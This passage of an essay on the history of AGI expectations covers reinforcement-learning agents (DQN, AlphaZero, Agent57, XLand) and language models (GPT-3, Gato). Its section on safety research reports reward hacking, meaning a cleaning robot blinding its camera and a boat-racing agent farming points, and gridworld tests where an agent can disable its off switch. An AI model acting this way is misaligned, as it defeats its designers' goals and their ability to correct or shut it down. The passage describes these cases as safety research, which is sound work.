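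His argument depends on using "general" to mean only breadth. Urban defines AGI as a machine that matches people across the board, which excludes a model that fails at things most people can do. Under Urban's definitions, a chatbot can be too broad to count as ANI but too uneven to count as AGI.

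## Reinforcement learning as the expected route, 2013 to 2021

DeepMind, which Shane Legg founded in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, was the best-known AGI company. Its researchers trained programs by reward, mostly on games, an approach that didn't quite match any of Urban's three routes to AGI. Between about 2013 and 2021, many people in AI, and many who worried about AI, expected the first general system to be an agent trained this way.

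### Why reward looked promising

Reinforcement learning appealed partly for theoretical reasons. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, both relied on reward. Engineers can reward a system for doing well at tasks as different as chess, driving and conversation, so a single learning method might work for all of them.

Jacobson (2015), in *Artificial intelligence program teaches itself to play Atari games*, reports Hassabis's view that reinforcement learning certainly works, because it is "something humans and animals use to learn". A program that learns from reward can also become better than its makers, since nobody has to show it the right move.

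TD-Gammon had used reinforcement learning successfully at backgammon, but the same approach did much less well at chess, Go and checkers. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) recall that many researchers concluded backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice lead a program to positions it would not otherwise try. Reinforcement learning could also become unstable when combined with neural networks. DeepMind bet that newer, deeper networks would overcome these problems. In an interview reproduced in St. Cloud State University's *The Deep Mind of Dennis Hassabis* (2015), Hassabis called reinforcement learning "equally important" to deep learning and described much of DeepMind's work as a combination of the two.

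### From pixels to action values

The first big success of this combination was the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. DeepMind tried it on seven games in 2013. The version that made the company famous appeared in Nature in February 2015, in Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues' *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, which reported results on 49 games.

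The network takes the last four screen images as input, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It outputs a number, called a Q-value, for each of the 4 to 18 actions the game allows. The Q-value estimates how much reward the program will collect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes picks one at random in case it finds something better. All its picks are random at the start of training, and the random share falls to 10 percent over the first million frames.

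The reward is the change in the game's score, which the designers simplified during training to 1 for any gain and −1 for any loss. The network begins with random settings, so its first estimates are meaningless. It improves them by comparing each estimate with a slightly better informed one from a step later, the Q-learning target:

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

- r is the reward the program has just received.
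- s′ is the new situation, and a′ is any action the program could take there.
- max Q(s′, a′) is the network's highest value for the new situation.
- γ (gamma), which DeepMind set to 0.99, makes later rewards count for slightly less.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the network gives "left" a value of 9, and the program moves left and breaks a brick, for a reward of 1. If the highest value on the next screen is 10, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, and training moves the estimate slightly from 9 toward 10.9. The target includes a real reward, the 1, along with another estimate, the 10. Over millions of such corrections, the estimates for earlier moves come to reflect the real rewards those moves led to.

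This procedure tends to go wrong with a large network, because successive frames are nearly identical and the program's current behavior determines what it sees. If it favors moving left, nearly all its experience comes from the left of the screen. DeepMind's remedy was experience replay, in which the program stores its recent experience, up to a million frames, and trains on small random samples of it. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), written by two members of the team, reports that performance fell severely without experience replay.

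The targets also cause problems because they come from the network being trained. Raising one estimate often raises the next target, which raises the estimate again. The 2015 version therefore calculates its targets with an older copy of the network and replaces the copy only at intervals.

### Forty-nine games, forty-nine networks

DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 games it achieved more than 75 percent of a professional games tester's score, which DeepMind counted as broadly human-level. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN trained on 50 million frames of each, or about 38 days of continuous play.

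DeepMind compared scores with the formula

normalised score = 100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

so that random button-pressing gets 0 percent and the tester gets 100. The 2013 paper gives scores of 1.2 for random play at Breakout, 31 for an expert human and 168 for DQN. The normalised score is 100 × (168 − 1.2) / (31 − 1.2), or about 560 percent. At Seaquest, a submarine game, the 2013 scores were 110, 28,010 and 1,705, which gives only about 6 percent. The average of the two is 283 percent, which would suggest a superhuman player, so it is more informative to count the games on which an agent reaches some standard.

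DQN did worst at games that require long plans, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to cross a room full of hazards before scoring anything. This is partly because DQN discounted future rewards by a factor γ of 0.99 per decision. It made 15 decisions a second, so a reward one minute away was 900 decisions away and counted for 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 1/8,500, of its full value. Even if random play had reached a reward that distant, it would hardly have affected DQN's estimates.

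DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each of 49 Atari games. The learning method was general, at least across those games, but each trained system was narrow. The Breakout network could not play Pong, for example. Hassabis told reporters that DQN could not transfer what it learned from one situation to another, which even toddlers can do.

Descriptions of DQN often blurred the distinction between the learning method and the networks it trained. Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN "a general purpose learning agent", which is fair to the method but misleading about any network it produced. Muehlhauser's standard required a system to solve new problems and transfer what it had learned. By that standard, none of the 49 networks was a step towards generality, though the method might have been.

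### A rung on the ladder

Hassabis described the result to the press as "the first significant rung on the ladder to proving general learning systems can work", according to Nature World News. He contrasted DQN with Deep Blue in an interview for Choi's *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch*. Programmers and grandmasters had put their knowledge of chess into Deep Blue, which played without learning anything. DQN's designers did not need to know how to win the games it played. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks, a strategy the team had not thought of.

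He was more cautious about what came next. He told Choi that we are "many many decades away from any kind of technology we need to worry about", and SiliconANGLE's *How Google's new AI plays video games like a human* (2015) quotes him as doubting that DQN was yet building conceptual or abstract knowledge. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman wrote in *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015) that people should think very seriously about AI safety. These positions are compatible if safety research also takes decades.

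Ben Goertzel, who had helped choose the name AGI, thought the Atari work was good but not a breakthrough. In *Google DeepMind's new Video Game AI*, he argued that simple video games are so small and specialized a domain that a system can ignore most of what an AI must handle in the real world. He also argued that designers can tune a system to this type of game without tuning it to any particular one. He wanted to see it learn new domains, "not just new games", and thought deep reinforcement learning was only a moderate part of what human-level intelligence requires.

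The forum post *Deepmind Plans for Rat-Level AI* discussed going from "sub-nematode" intelligence to a mammal that solves puzzles. It suggested that a genuinely rat-level AI within a couple of years would show that general intelligence needs no mysterious missing ingredient. But it also noted that a computer can simulate Atari games and Go perfectly, so DeepMind could generate as much practice as it liked, whereas a rat cannot practise escaping from a cat ten million times.

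### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Go has far more possible moves than chess, and before AlphaGo no program had beaten a professional without a handicap. The first version of AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves and another to judge positions, and both guided a search through possible continuations. It first learned to imitate the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. It beat a professional 5–0 in October 2015, before its match with Lee Sedol. Google's *AlphaGo* describes the use of general machine learning techniques, rather than hand-crafted rules, as the most significant aspect of the win.

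AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without the human games used to train AlphaGo. It used a single network, started with random play, and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing itself. In December, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

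AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's likely result. Before each move, the program searches many possible continuations, favoring moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. It then chooses a move based on how often the search tried each one. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to those frequencies and its estimate comes closer to the game's actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, which in turn produces better training data.

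In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It beat Elmo, the champion shogi program, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing which positions to examine. Training was short, but DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the practice games.

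Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, so the one that beat Stockfish at chess could not play shogi. Each network was as narrow as Deep Blue in that it could play only one game. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero's achievement a form of general learning, "albeit limited to three games", and adds that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

AlphaZero's method was also limited by its search, which needed to know exactly what position each move would lead to, so its designers supplied the rules. Few real tasks come with complete rules or an undisputed winner. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, Hassabis asks whether a system that plays Go like a champion could have invented the game, and he thinks today's systems are still far from being able to do so.

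### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, reliance on accumulated human knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies would stop any one system from getting far ahead. AlphaGo Zero played better than its predecessor without using centuries of human knowledge about Go. It was also simpler, and a single laboratory had built it.

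He was also struck by how quickly Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human. This had taken two years and had not required the recursive self-improvement that most of his argument had relied on. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress this fast. He granted that "AlphaGo clearly isn't a general AI", but he thought its rapid progress was odd if even a system with whatever makes people general could advance only slowly, one domain at a time.

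Hanson replied that the question was whether one AI system could overtake the rest of the world across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that were superhuman at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero was another such tool, and Hanson doubted that it was close to the last one needed. Programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He thought the complexity of the broadest existing systems, such as the human brain, would be better evidence than the simplicity of one capable Go program.

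Hanson was right that success at one game tells us little about breadth. AlphaZero soon strengthened Yudkowsky's case by mastering three games with one method, but board games with fixed rules represent few of the tasks in an economy. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could do without it in a domain that had taken people centuries to learn, as long as the program could produce its own practice, though neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could say how many other domains were like that.

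### Wider worlds

If an agent is narrow because it trains on one game, an obvious remedy is to train it on many. In December 2016 OpenAI, a laboratory founded in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, released Universe, a platform for training agents on more than a thousand games, websites and other programs. Agents used these programs through a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. OpenAI hoped to train a single agent that could use its experience of some programs to master others quickly.

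Universe never produced such an agent, and OpenAI soon moved on to more controllable games. The programs ran in real time, so an agent could not practise at thousands of times normal speed. Rewards were also rare. An agent that clicks at random will almost never book a flight, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave a more general version of this objection in a lecture the same month. He compared intelligence to a cake, with learning to predict observations without human labels as the cake itself, learning from labelled examples as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He based the comparison on how much information each gives the learner. He estimated that a reward provides a few bits once in a while, a label provides 10 to 10,000 bits, and predicting the next frames of a video provides millions. A learner that relies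 on reward alone therefore needs an enormous number of attempts. LeCun accepted that reward is useful but denied that it could supply most of what an intelligent system knows.

Alex Irpan, who worked on reinforcement learning for robots at Google, gave practical evidence of its limits in a February 2018 blog post, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*. One of the best Atari agents of the time needed 18 million frames, about 83 hours of play, to reach typical human performance, while most people pick up an Atari game within minutes. When he ran one method ten times on a simple balancing task with identical settings, three runs failed by chance. In another experiment, two agents that had trained together at laser tag played well against each other but badly against opponents from a different training run, so they were a long way from coping with a new game.

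OpenAI answered part of this criticism by training on a very large scale. OpenAI Five was a team of five agents that played Dota 2, a video game in which a match lasts about 45 minutes and players see only part of the map. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, after playing the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota against itself over ten months. So agents could learn long plans and teamwork from reward, but OpenAI had restricted the matches to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and the agents could only play Dota. OpenAI also used much the same learning system to train a robot hand to turn a block, which again shows that the method was general.

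DeepMind returned to Atari in March 2020 with *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), which presented the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard set. The agent learned 32 strategies that differed in how much weight they gave to novelty and to distant rewards, and a controller learned which ones to use for each game. The reward for novelty encouraged exploration when the score did not change. The strategies that gave distant rewards the most weight used a discount factor (γ) of 0.9999, so a reward 900 decisions away kept about 91 percent of its value.

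MuZero, another DeepMind program, had a higher average score than Agent57, 5,662 percent to 4,766, but it fell below the human benchmark on six games and played one of them, Venture, no better than at random. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues capped each game's score at 100 percent, MuZero averaged 90 percent and Agent57 averaged 100. They argued that the capped average is a better measure of generality because a very high score on one game can't make up for failure at another.

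Breadth of this kind required a lot of training. Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, about 41 years of continuous play, because that game penalizes missed gates only at the end of the run. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) later greatly reduced the number of frames needed. Agent57, like DQN, also had to learn each game separately.

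Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) addressed that limitation in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. They used XLand, DeepMind's simulated world of ramps, platforms and movable objects, in which a computer can generate vast numbers of games. The goals combine simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow one without being seen by an opponent. The agent receives its goal as part of its input, so the same network can play many games. It does not see its reward while playing, so it has to recognise when it has met the goal.

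DeepMind kept generating new games to suit its agents' current abilities, because training on a fixed set did not work well enough. Each generation of agents also learned from the last. After training on 700,000 different games, the agent could score in every test game that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag unlike anything in its training. When it did not know what to do, it often tried things out until it recognised that it had succeeded. About 30 minutes of further training could greatly improve its play at a new game, while an agent starting from scratch often failed completely.

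This was real transfer, but it was limited. Scoring at all is a lower standard than playing well. The games also fell short of the new domains Goertzel had asked for, because they all belonged to one very large domain, with the same controls and physics and the same four shapes in three colours.

| Agent | Where the learning method worked | What one trained agent could play |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 29 of 49 Atari games, at 75 percent of human level | One Atari game |
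| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi and Go | One board game |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2, and a robot hand | Dota 2 with 17 characters |
| Agent57 (2020) | All 57 Atari games | One Atari game |
| XLand agent (2021) | Games within XLand | Many XLand games, some of them new to it |

### "Reward is enough"

In 2021, David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, turned the expectation into an explicit hypothesis in *Reward is Enough*, written with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. They proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its food and deal with rival squirrels. An agent that learns to maximise one simple reward in a rich enough world might likewise acquire perception, memory, language and social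 skill, because each helps it collect more reward. If so, researchers would not need a separate theory of each ability, and a powerful reinforcement learner might become an AGI.

Some critics objected to reducing all objectives to a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes the claim that such a number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", but disputes that using one is the more general approach. Suppose a kitchen robot has three plans. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for both. No weighted average of speed and safety ranks the balanced plan highest, because it always gets 4 and one of the others always gets at least 5. The robot would choose the balanced plan if the designer rewarded the lower of the two scores instead, but the designer has to realise beforehand that balance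 matters.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves a different limit, which is that some tasks can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. For example, suppose we want an agent on a circular track to choose a direction and stick to it, and we don't mind which. If always going clockwise and always going anticlockwise both earn the maximum reward, then both directions must be equally good at every point on the track, so an agent that keeps switching direction also earns the maximum. Including the agent's previous direction in the description of the situation solves the problem, so the result shows a limit of simple rewards more than of reward in general.

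*Reward is not enough* (2022) concludes that reward maximisation does not explain what we observe about intelligence or help us build safe and robust agents, and that reinforcement learning has been shown to work only in "a limited class of applications".

The hypothesis is difficult to refute because it sets no time limit. Evolution arguably produced human intelligence by selecting for little more than reproductive success, but it took billions of years. Silver and his co-authors offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, the issue LeCun and Irpan had raised. Even if reward is enough in principle, some other method could lead to general AI faster.

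### The effect on safety research

People who expected AGI to be a reward-trained agent had a fairly definite idea of what might go wrong with it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI and two universities published in June 2016, gave the increasing promise of reinforcement learning as a reason to work on accidents. It described five problems, using the example of a robot that earns reward for cleaning an office:

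- The robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker, and its reward does not mention vases (negative side effects).
- It switches off its camera so that it cannot see any mess (reward hacking).
- Its owners have time to check only a few of its decisions (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with a wet mop near an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It applies habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

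In December 2016, OpenAI described a real case of reward hacking by an agent it had trained through Universe to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

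*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike, Legg and other DeepMind researchers, turned such problems into tests. It contains eight small grid worlds in which an agent moves around and collects reward. Each world has a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers actually want. In one, the agent can reach its goal faster by pushing a box into a corner, where the box gets stuck permanently. In another, it can press a button that disables its off switch. The team tested two standard reinforcement learning agents, and neither solved the worlds satisfactorily.

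Some of those failures were almost inevitable, because an agent that receives only the visible reward is not trained to improve the hidden score. The tests show that an agent that is better at maximising reward is not necessarily safer, but they do not measure how often designers of real systems will leave a gap between the reward and the behaviour they want.

The five problems were tied to reinforcement learning to different degrees. Safe exploration was urgent because agents like DQN begin by acting at random, which is harmless in Breakout but not in a kitchen. A system that already knew a good deal about mops and electrical sockets would need to experiment less. Scalable oversight, by contrast, applies to any system whose work people cannot fully check. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgments of which of two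 short clips looked better. Developers later adapted this technique to language models.

None of these examples required a general system. The boat-racing agent was very narrow, and an agent in a gridworld could do even less. Bostrom had set aside the simple programs involved in the Flash Crash, but Leike and his colleagues studied simple agents because they expected more capable ones to fail in similar ways.

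## Language models and breadth from text prediction, 2018 to 2023

DQN, AlphaZero and Agent57 were narrow systems produced by general learning methods. The first broad networks were instead trained to predict text. OpenAI built the best-known ones, the GPT models, in the same years that it trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2.

Language models fitted neither the narrow nor the general category. They were trained only to predict text, yet by 2020 a single model could translate, answer trivia questions and write passable news stories, while failing at arithmetic that a pocket calculator can do.

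### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The standard measure of error is

loss = −ln p(next token | all the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token. Suppose the training text contains "The capital of France is Paris". If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and if it gives 0.6, the loss is 0.5. Training reduces the average loss over billions of tokens.

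Text prediction doesn't require human labels, because the right answers are already in the text. The network also gets a correction at every token, whereas an Atari agent might wait thousands of frames to score a point. LeCun had made much the same argument for prediction in his cake analogy, although his example was video.

Some tokens are easy to predict from grammar alone, but others require knowledge or other skills. After "48 plus 76 is", a network can give 124 a high probability only if it has memorised the sum or can add. Being able to translate helps a network predict the French text on a page that gives each sentence in English and then in French. A large enough collection of text contains examples of many tasks, so a network that predicts all of it well should learn many of the skills involved.

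### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2018, developers still made a pretrained language model useful by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples of one task. This turned a broad model into a separate narrow system for each task.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, tried to do without a separate training dataset for each task, arguing that creating them would be very difficult to keep up as the number of tasks grew. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and learned from 40 gigabytes of web text. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue, because people online often write a summary after those letters.

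GPT-2 could do many tasks this way but was bad at most of them. It correctly answered only 4 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google. Its ability to translate a little French was more surprising, because OpenAI had tried to filter out non-English pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in the training data.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters. It trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with some books and Wikipedia. At about 0.7 words per token, that is 210 billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 4,800 years to read them. GPT-3 was therefore no better than the game-playing agents at learning from a human amount of experience, but a single course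 of training let it do many tasks.

### A worked prompt

A user gives GPT-3 a new task by writing some text for it to continue. For example:

```
p.l!a/n?t = plant
r/i.v-e!r = river
c!a.n/d?l.e =
```

The prompt doesn't include the rule, which is to delete the punctuation. But in a document that begins like this, "candle" is by far the most likely continuation. A model that has picked up the pattern gives a high probability to the first token of "candle", adds that token to the text, and repeats the process until the word is complete. Its parameters stay the same throughout, so it would keep nothing from this prompt if the next one were a request for French.

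Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on puzzles of this kind. It solved 8 percent of them with an instruction but no examples (the zero-shot setting), 45 percent with one example, and 67 percent with 100 examples. They called the last setting few-shot learning, though for most tasks they used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in at once. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to do new tasks from few or no examples.

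Brown and colleagues were unsure whether the examples in the prompt taught GPT-3 a new task or only showed it which of the tasks it already knew the user wanted. They thought the answer probably varied by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pretraining, because a few dozen sentence pairs aren't enough to learn French. But they thought it very likely that the model learned to solve the letter puzzles from the prompt, since it could hardly solve them without examples and such puzzles are rare on the web.

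"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports a check on whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers to arithmetic problems. Of 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, only 17 appeared in the training data in either of the two forms searched for. The model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling an answer. Memorisation was harder to rule out for some other tests, because a bug had left part of the test material in the training data.

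GPT-3 showed, to a small degree, both of Muehlhauser's marks of general intelligence: solving new problems and transferring knowledge between domains. No Atari network showed both. However, GPT-3's scores varied widely.

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the last word of a passage | 86% | 68% |
| Trivia questions | 71% | 68% |
| Natural Questions | 30% | 45% |
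| SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | 72 | 89 |
| High-school reading exams | 47% | 90% |
| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 49% | 76% |

Most of the results in the last column came from systems trained specifically for the test. Without such training, GPT-3 beat a few of them but did no better than chance on the last test, so its abilities were broad but uneven.

The breadth of language models' abilities surprised people who worked on them. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report of a discussion about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that these abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue with much larger models.

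### Gato

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tested whether a network could learn to act by predicting actions, as language models had learned many tasks by predicting text. They trained Gato, a network of 1.2 billion parameters, on 604 tasks. The same network could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato turns text, images and actions into one long sequence of tokens. It cuts images into small squares and represents each button press or joint movement as a number. During training, it predicts only text and actions. In use, it receives the current screen or camera image, predicts the next action, carries it out, and receives the result. Since different tasks can look alike, the team usually began with part of a successful demonstration to identify the task.

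Reinforcement learning contributed to Gato indirectly. For the simulated tasks, DeepMind trained specialist agents by reward and recorded their behaviour. Gato learned to imitate the recordings and received no reward itself. It resembled Muehlhauser's Kludge AI, except that one network had learned the specialists' behaviour, so nobody had to connect separate narrow programs.

Gato scored at least 50 on more than 450 of its tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the specialist scores 100. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games, but not at Breakout, where DQN had far outscored an expert. A network of the same size and design that trained only on Atari beat the average human at 44 games, so at that size Gato's breadth lowered its performance. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they expected larger versions to do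 better.

To measure transfer, DeepMind's researchers kept four tasks out of the training data, then fine-tuned smaller versions of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. They compared a version trained on all the remaining data with versions trained on less.

- Training on everything helped most when the task was to swing up and balance a pole, or to assemble parts with a simulated robot. Training only on text and pictures didn't help with the pole, and made the assembly results worse.
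- On a task of collecting apples in a simulated 3D world, practice in that world was already enough. Text and pictures helped here, perhaps because the scenes looked fairly natural.
- On the Atari game Boxing, no earlier training helped, and a network that started from scratch seemed to do better.

Gato's best result on transfer came from the robot arm. In training, the arm had always stacked a red block on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60 percent of the time, while a network that learned from those demonstrations alone succeeded once in 200 attempts. But the new task differed only slightly from the old one, and there was little sign that knowledge from one kind of task, such as captioning, helped much with a very different one, such as boxing.

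Gato also lacked GPT-3's ability to learn a new task from examples in the prompt. In early tests, including a demonstration of a new environment in the prompt made no significant difference to its performance. Reed and colleagues attributed this to Gato's short memory of 1,024 tokens. One camera image can take up more than a hundred tokens, so in some environments the prompt held only a few moments of the demonstration. They had to fine-tune Gato for each new task, as developers had done with language models in 2018.

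DeepMind followed Gato with *RoboCat* (2023), a robot-control network trained in much the same way. It covered 253 tasks and practised new ones to produce training data for its next version. It still needed 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations to learn each new real-world task.

### Which abilities came early

Urban's 2015 list described software in general. It put calculus and translation among the easy tasks, and vision, movement and understanding picture books among the hard ones. The list is a rather poor predictor of the order in which language models acquired their abilities.

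Language models learned to read and write early. GPT-3 scored 85 on a test of conversational questions about short passages, some of them from children's stories, a few points below people. Brown and colleagues asked roughly 80 Americans to tell its short news articles from real ones, and the participants were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Given the invented verb "to screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote a sentence about two people who "screeghed" at each other and then went out for ice cream.

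Translation was also an early ability, as Urban's list suggests, but mostly into English. GPT-3 scored 39 from French into English on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches one by a person. The best specially trained system its makers could find scored 35, though they suspected that better ones existed. From English into French, GPT-3 scored 33, against 46 for the best such system they found. English made up 93 percent of GPT-3's training text, so it was much better at writing English than French.

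Language models were late to learn arithmetic, which computers have done since the 1940s. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, but only 80 percent of three-digit additions, about 10 percent of five-digit additions and 29 percent of two-digit multiplications. A calculator follows a procedure that works for numbers of any length, whereas GPT-3 had to predict the digits of the answer straight after the question.

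In 2022, researchers found that models could do much better when the examples in the prompt included the steps of the reasoning as well as the answer. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since updated), a textbook, describes this method, called chain-of-thought prompting. To multiply 24 by 42, the model might first write that 24 × 40 is 960, then that 24 × 2 is 48, and then add them to get 1,008. Each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Even adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer often worked. GPT-3's 2020 scores therefore depended partly on how people asked the questions, and were lower than such a model could achieve.

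GPT-3 was also weak at spelling and could almost never identify a word spelled backwards. Dr. Fill, the crossword program, had the same weakness. A token usually covers several letters, so GPT-3 does not process letters one by one.

Common sense about physical things was also unreliable. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Movement came last, as Urban would have expected. Gato succeeded in stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes 24.5 percent of the time with one set and 66.5 percent with another.

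The supply of data explains which tasks are easy for machines better than Urban's idea that the easy tasks are those recent in evolution. If he were right, reading and writing should be easy, but so should long addition. The web contains a great deal of prose, much less step-by-step arithmetic, and almost no records of what a robot's joints should do. Reed and colleagues noted that no web-scale dataset existed for control tasks. If they were right about the obstacle, movement came late partly for lack of data and might improve quickly once somebody collected it.

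### Yudkowsky, Ngo and Kokotajlo on GPT-3

Yudkowsky had taken AlphaGo Zero as evidence that a simple design could beat accumulated expertise. In 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's post and commented, below the LessWrong copy of MIRI's essay, that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wrote that an off-the-shelf transformer with a lot of computing power had beaten many kinds of specialised algorithms without fine-tuning, and that a year later it was much better just because OpenAI had made it bigger.

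Kokotajlo was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead, because GPT-3 did not hold the record on many individual tasks, but he thought it was far ahead on a whole collection of tasks without fine-tuning. A year later he judged that it had been a year or two ahead of everyone else. That lead was much smaller than the one Yudkowsky had imagined in 2008, in which a single AI overtakes the whole world.

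The comparison with AlphaGo Zero also fails because GPT-3 got its abilities from what people had written, whereas AlphaGo Zero used no human knowledge. Another commenter on the same post anticipated this difference in 2017, arguing that a general AI would have to get most of its knowledge from "the testimony of human beings", as people do, because it can't see the whole world the way it can see a Go board.

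Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3 in late 2021 in a written dialogue with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. They considered whether its "shallow pattern-memorisation" counted against Yudkowsky's view of intelligence. Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3 was "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", because Dario Amodei, who had helped to lead the work on it, had made something like a prediction of it. Yudkowsky could not recall making a comparable one. But he did not believe that developers could reach human-level performance just by enlarging the same design to 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

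He also granted that GPT-3 had "a real breadth advantage" in some areas over a person at the 10th percentile of human intelligence, but he thought this breadth mattered little because GPT-3 lacked that person's depth. In his view, GPT-3 could rearrange sentences about economics without understanding any economics. He considered this ability about as relevant to scientific talent as a calculator's arithmetic, or even less relevant.

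As a test, Ngo suggested giving people an economics textbook for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 what happens to inflation when a government prints money. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook. He said a fair comparison would have a person read a thousand arguments about inflation on Reddit and practise writing more of them. When Ngo asked about a future model that could hold its own in a debate with a professor of economics, Yudkowsky replied that it could do this without being able to do science, provided its points already existed somewhere on the internet.

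Yudkowsky's distinction between repeating good arguments and finding new ones is reasonable, but it makes his view hard to test by how well an AI converses. He accepted few achievements short of original science as evidence of depth, and as Ngo pointed out, most people don't do original science either. Yudkowsky did commit himself on one point, saying it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AIs that could hold humanlike conversations and run their own corporations but were still not much good at science. His view therefore allows for AIs that converse well but are not much good at science, as long as they cannot also run a business.

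### Are language models narrow?

Some writers still class language models as narrow AI. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, write that generative AI "remains a form of narrow AI", citing another paper. They define narrow AI as systems that lack versatility and are meant for precise tasks, such as medical diagnosis, image recognition, chess and "text processing".

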